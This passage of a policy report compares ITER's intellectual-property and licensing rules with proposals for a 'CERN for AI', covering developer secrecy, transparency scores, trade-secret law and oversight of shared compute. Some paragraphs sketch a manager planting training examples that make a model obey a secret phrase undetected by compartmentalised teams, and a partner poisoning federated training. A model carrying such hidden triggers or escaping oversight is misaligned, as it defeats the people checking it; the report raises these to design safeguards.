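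A single jig is weak evidence that the system works for more valuable inventions. Takano expected the number of records to grow but gave no totals for declarations or licences. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members regularly use one another's inventions or mainly file declarations that other members don't read.

Auditors have found signs that the rules discourage some suppliers. In its *Report on the annual accounts of the European Joint Undertaking for ITER*, the European Court of Auditors (2015) looked at a policy that Fusion for Energy adopted in 2013 to attract industry and increase competition. The agency offered contractors exclusive rights to exploit their new inventions outside fusion, and non-exclusive rights within it. Our Italian company might therefore be the only one allowed to sell the cooling step to makers of hospital scanners. The agency would hardly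 have needed this policy if companies had been happy to give up exclusive rights for an ITER contract.

The court also noted that Europe might fail to secure the access rights it owes the ITER Organization, and that the agency had adopted special contract clauses to reduce this risk. The court mentioned no dispute in its comments on intellectual property, but this is only mildly reassuring because members could settle a dispute without publicity. Article 25 of the treaty provides for consultation and then mediation by the chair of the Council, or by a neutral member if the chair's own government is involved. Arbitration requires both sides to agree, so if one refused, no court under the treaty could force it to hand over a design.

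More recently, the European Commission evaluated the European agency and said it should improve knowledge transfer, among other things, according to Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The evaluation covered all the agency's work and did not single out the licences between members.

### Private companies enter fusion

When the members signed the treaty, they expected public programmes to learn from ITER first and industry to benefit later. ITER Organization's *ITER enters a shared-information era* notes that there was almost no private fusion industry in 2006. Investors have since put billions of dollars into companies that want to build their own reactors, some before ITER is running. The Annex lets members sub-license inventions to such companies, but a start-up must first find out which of ITER's documents it needs.

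In May 2024 more than thirty fusion companies attended a workshop at ITER's headquarters, where many asked for a public list of documents and an official way to request them. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a British company, said that it had been "challenging to get a hold of information from ITER", though his company had had some success through personal contacts with ITER scientists. Others worried that they would waste money on tests ITER had already done.

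ITER had more than a million documents, many of them poorly catalogued. Many also contained background intellectual property that ITER did not own, so staff had to check them before release. A supplier's secret in one drawing could delay a whole file, even if the start-up requesting the file had no interest in that drawing.

In November 2023 the ITER Council asked the ITER Organization to work with private companies, and the organisation formally launched a project to do so on 1 November 2024. According to ITER Organization's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*, companies based in member countries can now request technical documents. Staff check each request for export restrictions and for intellectual property that belongs to others, and the company must sign a user agreement. By April 2026 ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents through the project, about 1 per cent of the million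 or more it holds.

Other material is open to everyone. ITER publishes a handbook on the reactor's design and the lessons from building it, with all chapters due by the end of 2026. It also releases the *ITER technical reports*, mostly internal reports of wider interest that nobody has submitted to a journal. In late 2025 it made two important simulation programs open source. The ITER Organization could release software immediately if it owned everything or if the background material was already public. Otherwise, every relevant owner of background intellectual property had to agree first, so one company that had contributed a small part of a program could have delayed the release of the whole program.

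ITER has also let companies into some of its scientific work. Loarte (2025) reports that staff of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest private fusion company in the world, joined ITER's international tokamak physics groups in 2025 on the same basis as staff from public institutes. (A tokamak, such as ITER, is a ring-shaped reactor that holds hot gas in place with magnets.) ENN, a Chinese company, has also completed the formal steps to join. ITER has signed an agreement with TAE Technologies, a private company, to cooperate on devices that heat the gas with beams of particles. China Fusion Energy Co signed a memorandum of cooperation with ITER in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications*. The European agency made its own agreements with Proxima Fusion, Novatron and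 Gauss Fusion in 2025.

Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights*, an industry blog, describes this as a move away from the old assumption that ITER would finish the machine and then pass on what it had learned. Delays contributed to the change, because ITER had to show that it was useful before the reactor worked. Access still depends on where a company is based. In a report on the 2024 workshop, Science|Business noted that wholly UK-based companies would not receive all of ITER's knowledge. It also noted that some people in the private sector doubted there was much to learn.

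The companies have not taken on an equivalent duty to share. The Annex binds the members and, through contracts, their suppliers, but it doesn't require a start-up that only reads ITER's documents to offer its own results in return. Michael Segal of Commonwealth Fusion Systems told the workshop that private companies might reach certain milestones first, and that "some of the lessons" they learned could help ITER and others. The word "some" leaves the choice of what to share to the companies. If they overtake ITER, more of the most useful knowledge about fusion will belong to organisations that can decide what to publish.

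Frontier AI has already reached that stage, since companies rather than a public project train the leading models. ITER's members agreed to free research licences when commercial fusion was still far off. The founders of an AI cluster would have to negotiate with companies that already earn money from their secrets. Those companies could cite ITER's exception for trade secrets as a reason to keep theirs.

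### The operator's privileged view

The confidential licence in clause 4.2.3 is the most useful part of ITER's rules for such a cluster, because it allows a neutral operator to see a secret that the co-owners may not see. In the cluster that A, B and C share, A could let the operator examine its training program under a similar licence. B would gain no right to see or use A's methods, despite owning part of the cluster.

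A would need to trust the operator's staff. ITER's treaty forbids the organisation's employees to take instructions from any government and forbids the members to try to influence them. But members may second their own people to the organisation, and each appointment under the treaty is for up to five years. In March 2026, one member accounted for 684 of the organisation's 1,091 staff, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School. An engineer who has read a supplier's secret file may later go home and work for a competitor, still knowing the secret even though confidentiality rules can make it unlawful to use it there.

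Compensation is also an imperfect remedy. A magnet maker might accept money for the loss of one process among many, but if an operator leaked A's most valuable algorithmic secrets, the damage could exceed what the operator could pay. If a non-contractual claim exceeded ITER's funds and insurance, raising the budget to cover it would require the members' unanimous agreement. The treaty also gives the organisation legal immunities, which could complicate a lawsuit. An AI company would probably want better guarantees before it gave an operator level 4 access to its code and weights.

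ITER's licence also has a different purpose. It lets the operator use a supplier's secrets because it needs them to build or run the reactor safely. The operator of an AI cluster could usually run A's job without understanding A's methods, so A could reasonably refuse to reveal anything under a licence that covered only operation and repair. The closest thing to oversight in clause 4.2.3 is the provision on safety and quality control, which applies only to secrets in parts supplied to ITER and only where a regulator requires them.

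Article 20 of the treaty allows members to use ITER technology solely for peaceful purposes and forbids them to pass it on for making nuclear weapons. Enforcement depends on members taking "appropriate measures" and consulting one another. The article gives neither the organisation nor the other members a right to inspect a national laboratory. The licence records described in clause 4.1.5 would show that a member had received a design, but not whether its engineers had used the design in a power plant or a weapon.

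Under the ITER treaty, the Council appoints an independent assessor every two years to examine the management of the organisation itself. The assessor may have access to any staff, books and records they consider necessary, must respect rules on confidential business information, and reports only to the Council. An inspector of workloads on a shared AI cluster could have similar powers, but the partners would first have to agree to let someone examine their own work as well as the operator's.

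They would also need to decide what the inspector could tell them. ITER's members don't need a report on the Italian company's heating schedule, because they can test whether the magnet works. B and C could not judge A's job by whether it works, because a harmful job can run as smoothly as a harmless one. The operator's confidential access would protect B and C only if its licence covered checks for misuse and it warned them of any it found.

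## What do frontier AI developers keep secret, and why?

Frontier AI developers don't declare what they keep secret, so outsiders have to infer it from gaps in the developers' published reports, from lawsuits, and from what a few more open companies publish. By contrast, a company that supplies parts to ITER has to declare its secrets before it signs the contract, though it doesn't have to reveal them.

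### What a rival would gain

The table lists the five kinds of information that matter most to a competitor and shows which level of disclosure would expose each to the co-owners of a cluster. The four levels run from hours of computing (level 1) to code and weights (level 4).

| What the developer withholds | What a rival gains from it | Level that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it | 4 |
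| Algorithmic secrets | Cheaper training, or a better model for the same money | 4 |
| Training data | Sources worth buying, and ways of producing more data | 4 |
| Computing used to train a model | An estimate of what the model cost and how ambitious it is | 1, if the rival can tell which model the job produced |
| Division of chips among projects | The developer's priorities and likely next products | 2 in outline, 3 in detail |

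If partner B copied the weights of A-7, the programming assistant that partner A trained in June, B could immediately run the model and train it further, for instance to remove A's safety restrictions. But B could not learn from the weights how to build a successor. For that, B would want A's algorithmic secrets, which carry over from one model to the next. If one of A's methods halves the computing that training requires, then without it B would need 28.8 million chip-hours to match a model that took A 14.4 million.

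Developers get training data by collecting text from the web, buying licences from publishers, paying people to write examples and generating more with other models. A rival who knew the sources could approach the same sellers. A rival who saw the instructions for the paid writers could also tell which skills the developer was trying to improve.

A's chip-hours would let B estimate how much computing A used to train A-7. Suppose A's chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Each then performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 14.4 million chip-hours come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about the same amount to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Most frontier developers don't publish how much computing their models took to train. B could learn more by comparing its estimate with A-7's test scores. If B's own model had needed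 twice the computing for similar scores, B would suspect that A had found a better method, though it wouldn't know what the method was.

Two smaller developers have revealed how they divide their spending. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million. IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on finding good training settings, $2 million on the final run and $2 million on later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent $6 million of its $7–8 million on computing. A competitor could tell from these figures that IBM put much more emphasis on preparing its data than Writer did. At a frontier developer, a similar breakdown of chips by project might reveal a new product months before its launch.

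### From open papers to the GPT-4 report

AI companies used to publish much of this. In 2017, Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a public paper. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's full weights for fear of misuse, but still described how the model worked. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, the mixture of its training text and the amount of computing used to train it.

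OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it confirmed that the model was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, along with the hardware, the computing power used for training, the training method and how the dataset was built. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

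OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which item. It did plan to share some of the withheld technical details with additional third parties it selected, who would advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

### Measuring the secrecy

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures how much developers have disclosed since then. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on one leading model each, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the computing it used in the model's final training run. Two researchers judged every indicator independently and agreed in 89 per cent of cases. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

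The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM received 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney each received 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shares any information about its training data or the risks of its models.

Scores were lowest for the resources used to build a model. The table shows the percentage of available points some of the companies earned in three of these areas. "Data sources" covers how a company gets its data, and "data contents" covers the size and composition of the data and whether outsiders can obtain or reproduce them.

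| Company and model | Data sources | Data contents | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

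Even these scores may make the companies look more open than they are. A company can get a point for explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. It can generally also get one for explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

The drop from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. The group of companies also changed, and only seven prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. But the harder test probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two, although both submitted reports. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

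IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. Disclosure may be easier for companies that sell to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four that do earned about five times as many points for these resources as the others. But a $10 million model is small by frontier standards, and being open about it may do IBM little harm. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing.

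The 2025 index covers models that were current in May 2025, and Epoch AI's table of newer models suggests that little has changed since. The table has a training compute estimate for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is only suggestive, because the table also has no estimate for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6.

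### What open-weight developers withhold

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights and then run, study and further train the models. On a shared cluster, that access would require level 4 disclosure. These companies are the best evidence that a developer can survive without keeping its weights secret.

Most developers that release a model's weights still keep secret much of what others would need to reproduce it. Of the five companies in the index that released the weights of their leading model, only IBM also released code that others could use to train it. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points overall, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, less than the average for all 13 companies. DeepSeek disclosed what hardware it used, how long the final training run took and how it divided its computing among teams. Like Meta and Alibaba, it disclosed the size of its training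 data but little about where the data came from.

Companies also release the weights of some models and keep others secret. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and its closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores the open model at about 141 on its capabilities index and GPT-5 at 150. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen 3 model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists the later Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service. Meta's Llama 4 was open, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed.

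The partners in a cluster therefore could not assume that a company that publishes some of its weights would let them inspect the rest. Published weights also would not show whether the company had used its share of the cluster properly, because it could have trained other models there without releasing them.

### How long a secret keeps its value

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

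For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, slightly more than GPT-5 from August 2025 but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) from November 2025. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of its recalculations. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

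Other comparisons suggest the lead is longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that open models lag by six to seven months in hacking skills.

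If competitors can match a model's scores within four to seven months, the methods behind it probably don't give its developer a lead of several years. A would then lose less by showing its partners last year's training code than by showing this month's. But the lag measures only scores, which competitors may have matched by discovering the same methods, finding different ones, using more computing, or training on the leading model's answers. A method that halves A's costs could stay valuable long after B matches A's results at twice the cost.

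The lag also leaves out models that leading companies have not released. Epoch AI notes that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger. These models matter most to the co-owners of a cluster, because a partner that wanted to misuse the machines would have no reason to put its model on sale.

### What the law protects

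A developer could in principle patent a training method, but it would have to publish the method and would have difficulty discovering whether a rival was using it inside a private data centre. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see relatively little other protection for AI technology, which is one reason companies rely on trade secrets.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year sets a similar condition. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it gives up the property right. If A showed its training code to B's engineers without any duty of confidentiality, it could therefore lose its protection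 against everyone, not only B.

A can avoid this with a contract in which B and C agree to use A's information only for oversight, to limit which employees can read it, and to keep it secret after leaving the project. A government partner such as C would also have to make sure its freedom of information law allowed it to refuse requests for A's files.

Even with a good contract, B might prefer not to look. The law lets a company use a method it discovers independently, but B would find it harder to prove independent discovery if its engineers had recently read A's code. B could protect itself by sending lawyers or auditors who take no part in its research, though they might understand less of what they saw.

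xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how difficult it is to enforce these rights after a secret has escaped. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, xAI sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. As reported by Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, she found that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time.

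By June the case had narrowed to xAI's allegation that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had described its late-stage training methods for Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), Lin rejected this claim because xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. Even if Li had disclosed them, Lin found, a company does not break the federal law just by passively receiving a secret.

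Lin dismissed the case on 15 June and barred xAI from refiling it. xAI gave notice of appeal in July, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the case is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. OpenAI has asked xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs.

If the ruling stands, A has another reason to insist on a contract. Suppose A's staff carelessly described a training method at a partners' meeting. A might have no claim against B for hearing it. A would have to prove that B later used it or passed it on, and B would probably use it on computers that A could not inspect.

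A newer dispute, between Apple and OpenAI, concerns hardware rather than AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that Apple sued OpenAI in July and that OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November 2026. In a statement in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Countersuit Accuses Apple of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026), Apple says a court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Courts can evidently act faster than they did for xAI, at least when the owner of the secrets has stronger evidence.

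Competition law may also limit what A and B tell each other, even if both are willing. The EU bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, and under the European Commission's guidelines, competitors can break this rule by exchanging sensitive information. Such exchanges carry a similar risk under US antitrust law. Suppose A tells B that it will spend the summer on a programming assistant. B might then drop its own assistant and build something else. Customers would have fewer programming assistants to choose from, even though the companies never agreed to divide the market.

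A level 3 record of future plans would therefore be riskier than a level 1 record of last month's totals. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, but it does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. The partners could argue that they need workload records to prevent misuse. That argument would be stronger if A's detailed records went to C or an independent inspector, and B received only the totals and any warning of misuse.

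### What the law makes developers disclose

Some governments already require developers to reveal part of what they would rather keep secret. Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator on request. The documentation must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing and energy the training used. OpenAI left most of these items out of its GPT-4 report.

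The public gets less information. The company must publish a summary of its training content, but according to the Act's preamble this should be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. The company must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, again subject to trade secret protection. The regulator must keep what it receives confidential. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, including the source code if necessary, so the law already provides for something like level 4 disclosure to an official who doesn't compete with the developer.

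California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model that covers, among other things, its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. These larger developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

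A developer may black out parts of these published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Co-owners could usefully copy this rule, because readers at least learn that something is missing, as ITER's staff do from a supplier's declaration.

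Another California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and makes no exception for trade secrets. A federal court refused xAI's request to block it. In July 2026 the state was defending that decision before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins, other developers may challenge similar laws.

None of these laws would give B or C a right to see A's work, and they don't cover every model that might be trained on a cluster. A-7 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is well below California's threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks and imposes additional safety duties. The EU's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security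 purposes, so a partner that trained a model for secret use by its own government might have no duties to the regulator.

It is too early to tell whether these laws have made developers more open. Companies wrote their reports for the 2025 index in May and June of that year, before the EU's duties took effect in August. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher, but most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, which reveal little about what a company runs on its chips.

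### Competition, lawsuits and security

The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for algorithmic secrets. A developer may pay for many failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a rival who reads the finished code gets the result without paying for the failures. If all developers had to publish such methods immediately, they would have less reason to look for them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also treat their investments in computing as a competitive advantage and keep them quiet.

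Developers also keep training data secret because they worry about lawsuits. Copyright owners have sued several of them over the data they used, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a list of sources could help other copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a model's risks may increase a company's liability if the model later harms someone. A developer may therefore call its data a trade secret when it is mainly afraid of being sued.

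The security case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A company can block a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it can't recall stolen weights. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyber attacks, unmonitored. The victims could be people with no connection to the company, so a developer would have good reason to guard its weights even if it had no competitors. To a lesser extent, this also applies to algorithmic secrets, since a hostile government with enough chips could use them to train a dangerous model.

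Security is a poor reason to withhold most of the other information. Nobody could steal or misuse a model by learning which newspapers licensed their articles or how much water the data centre used. Eight of the 13 companies in the index even describe how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other things. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

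The security case for guarding a particular model also weakens over time. Once anyone can download an open model that is equally good at hacking, keeping A-7's weights secret protects the public much less, although A could still lose customers if the weights leaked. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for hacking skills, this might happen six or seven months after A-7's release. If A still cited only security after that, its partners would have reason to suspect a commercial motive.

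They would have the same reason if A refused to share facts a thief couldn't use, or refused to show sensitive material even to a vetted inspector under strict controls. A company can have both motives at once, so the partners would do better to judge each item separately than to argue about A's sincerity. If A refused on security grounds to tell C its chip-hours, C could reply that the operator already measures them. But A would be right to refuse to give C a copy of A-7's weights, even if it was also thinking of its sales.

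The partners would need different safeguards for the two concerns. A's commercial worry is mainly about B, so A might accept an inspector who has no AI products to sell. Its security worry extends to the inspector, because hackers could break into even an honest inspector's laptop. To meet that concern, the partners would have to let very few people look at the weights, and only on the cluster.

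## Do proposals for a "CERN for AI" keep CERN's openness?

Under most proposals for a "CERN for AI", the organization would publish a good deal of research but restrict access to its most capable models. The proposals contain much less on what members could learn about one another's computing jobs on the shared machines.

Advocates of a "CERN for AI" use the name mainly because of how CERN brings together money and skill. Chatham House describes CERN's legacy as governments pooling expertise and funding to build machines that no single country could have built. The proposed bodies are quite different from one another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions one that would only provide computing for any large AI research project, one that would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and one that would study how to control AI systems.

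These bodies would need different kinds of oversight. Members who train one model together can ask their own staff about the work, but members of a body that only supplied chips would know as little about one another's jobs as A, B and C do.

### Open research and closed models

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposes a European institute with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, at no more than five sites, at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Most of the research would belong to an open lower tier, which private companies could join as partners. An upper tier would house models whose capabilities exceed a risk threshold, some defensive work such as automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering, and a unit that collects and analyses reports of AI risks.

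The upper tier would follow the third and fourth steps of a five-step security scale from the US think tank RAND, which is separate from the four levels of disclosure. A system at the third step can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and one at the fourth can stop most standard operations by the leading hacking agencies. The institute would guard its unpublished improvements to algorithms as well as its model weights. CERN, by contrast, expects its physicists to explain how they reached a result.

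Any government that wanted access to upper-tier research would also have to meet strict cybersecurity thresholds. The rule is sensible, because a thief could get the same file from the worst-protected member as from the institute. But a member with weak computer security would know the least about the most dangerous work, however much it had paid. Letting its inspectors read files at the institute might help, since they would not need to copy anything onto their government's network.

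*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned this sketch into a detailed plan. Full members would get votes and access to the upper tier. At first, these would be the countries of the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and see only the lower tier. Each research programme would start with a three-month trial, during which its director would have to defend the programme's plan before independent experts. The institute's leaders would then assign the programme to a tier.

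The institute would release its most advanced models in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous each model was. Anyone could download a model that posed little risk. If open release seemed too dangerous, for instance because the model was good at hacking or synthetic biology, the institute would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only remotely.

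CERN's experiments become more open as their data age, whereas this institute would become more closed as its models improved. The plan has no timetable like the one under which CMS eventually releases its data to outsiders. It could add one for model weights, since the security reason for withholding them weakens once equally capable models are freely available.

In other respects, Petropoulos and colleagues want more openness than CERN practises. The institute would tell the public what its models can do and what goals it has given them, even during training, whereas CERN's collaborations keep unfinished results confidential. Inside the institute, staff would share information by default, and hiding it without a clear security reason could end a programme. For the institute's own models, the public would thus get some of the information in a level 3 record.

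Members would get much less detail about daily work. A board of political representatives, one per country, would receive quarterly reports and decide strategy, but would have no say in daily operations. One group of independent experts would audit strategic matters and publish part of its findings. Another would check whether the institute followed its own safety and security rules.

Petropoulos and colleagues defend this distance by pointing to public bodies that can account for every euro in a small project but cannot explain why they started the larger programme. They also blame added bureaucracy for a decline at DARPA, the US defence research agency. These are good reasons to spare researchers constant paperwork, but they are less persuasive when the concern is misuse, which may consist of a single job. If somebody ran a harmful job in the first week of January, the board might not read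 about it until the end of March.

The plan most resembles the cluster of A, B and C in its section on funding, where the institute rents spare computing to private companies. A company that rented a tenth of the 200,000 superchips for a month would have more computing than A needed to train A-7. The institute would have to count the company's hours to bill it, which would more or less satisfy level 1, but nothing in the plan would require the company to disclose more.

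Two other parts of the plan could fill this gap. The plan proposes a research programme on tamper-resistant hardware that helps verify how people use AI chips, and the institute could require renters to use such hardware once it works. The plan also includes penalties for members, ranging from suspended voting rights to expulsion, which the ITER treaty lacks. The plan's examples of serious breaches are unauthorised transfers of technology and deliberate obstruction, but the founders could add misuse of the machines.

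### Secrets in compartments

Brundage's more ambitious proposal would merge the leading companies' work into one civilian project that many countries would oversee. The companies would first build secure data centres together, then cooperate on safety, and only later combine their chips and methods to develop more capable models. Finally, they would distribute the benefits around the world, perhaps by releasing weaker versions of the models.

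He argues that weights must stay secret to be safe from theft, but that a project that hides its whole design gets less criticism from outside experts and may look to other countries like an attempt to race ahead. He therefore wants the project to tell the rest of the world what its security work is for and how it makes decisions.

The companies would reveal more to one another at each stage. At first they might share power and physical security but keep separate chips, and Brundage does not say whether one company could then check another's jobs. In the second stage, each company's experts would attack the others' models to find their faults. B's engineers might spend a week trying to make A-7 write malicious software, and would learn a lot about its weaknesses without seeing its code. In the third stage, the companies would combine algorithmic secrets they had kept from each other.

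That last stage creates a new danger, because anyone who knew all the methods could take them to a rival project. Brundage suggests testing a system of compartments. One team might know how the project prepares its training data, a second how it rewards a model for good answers, and a third how it runs the finished model cheaply. An engineer who left could then reveal only their own team's methods.

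He concedes that too many compartments could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. One reason is that his plan relies on staff to expose leaders who make false claims about the technology, for example about who has access to it, and staff can only do this if they know the truth. Suppose a manager slips examples into the training data that teach a model to obey a secret phrase. The data team might notice odd examples without knowing what effect they had. The testers would see the finished model but wouldn't know which phrase to try. The rules would discourage the two teams from sharing what they had seen.

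The project could give an inspector access to every compartment, but then one person would know the whole recipe, which the compartments are meant to prevent. It could reduce this risk by showing the inspector only the compartments relevant to a particular suspicion, though a well-hidden instruction may give no sign of where to look.

If compartments turn out to be unworkable, Brundage would rely instead on the project's advantage in computing power. That advantage is easier to combine with openness, because a rival can copy an efficient training method after reading about it, but would still have to buy the chips to match a cluster of 100,000. Partners who relied more on their machines and less on their methods could therefore safely show each other more.

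His method for starting the project might also help with disclosure. Company A would commit 1 per cent of its computing, B would match it, A would raise its share to 3 per cent, and so on, so that neither takes a large risk at any step. They could exchange records the same way, starting with last month's chip-hours and moving on to types of job once both had kept their word. The method works less well for level 4 material, because a company that has shown its training code cannot make it secret again if the other stops cooperating.

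Brundage deliberately leaves open which results the companies could sell and which they would give away. This may matter more than anything else in the plan to a company deciding whether to join. Company A would lose little by explaining a method to company B if B could use it only for joint research, but A could lose customers if B were free to build a competing product with it. Brundage also suspects that governments would have to grant the companies special permission under competition law.

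### Shared secrets among middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and a fair number of chips but are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. The partnership would develop advanced models for its members so that they would not depend on American or Chinese companies.

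The partnership's rules on intellectual property resemble ITER's more than CERN's. It would protect what members already own and share what they create together, including industrial secrets. Because frontier AI depends mainly on trade secrets, the partners would often face the same problem as ITER's magnet maker. If a French company brought a private method for filtering training text and a joint team improved it, the other members might have a right to the improvement but not to the original method.

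Members could regularly share research findings with one another, but the proposal contains no general duty to publish them. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these options. For illustration, Abecassis and colleagues assume the models would be licensed.

They argue that a partnership would spread technology more widely than a single country would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding everything. This depends on how the members vote. If members had to agree unanimously to share technology, as ITER's Council must on its rules for licences to non-member countries, one reluctant member could stop the others from sharing it. Under a majority vote, disagreement could lead to the wider sharing they hope for.

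They also list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members, whereas CERN excludes military work. A government that expected the partnership to improve its defences would have good reason to oppose publishing the methods, even if it had no commercial interest in them.

Abecassis and colleagues do not say whether members could run separate jobs on the partnership's chips or look at one another's jobs, and they say little about what one user could do with the machines. They do discuss the danger that a foreign owner of a data centre might use its control of the building to tamper with a model or cut off access. To limit this danger, they would have the partnership use as little foreign-owned computing as possible.

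One technique they recommend could even make oversight harder. In federated learning, several computing centres help train a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. They cite a collaboration between GENCI, which runs French research computing, and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can already pool computers this way. A hospital could contribute without handing over patient records. But a member could also add harmful training examples that the other members would never see, so those members would have to detect the effect in the shared model.

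### Competition and the case for publishing

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds no consistent view of the purpose of a "CERN for AI". It identifies five concepts in earlier proposals and suggests judging their value with Porter's five forces, a standard business strategy tool. The tool covers competition among existing firms, the ease of entry for new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

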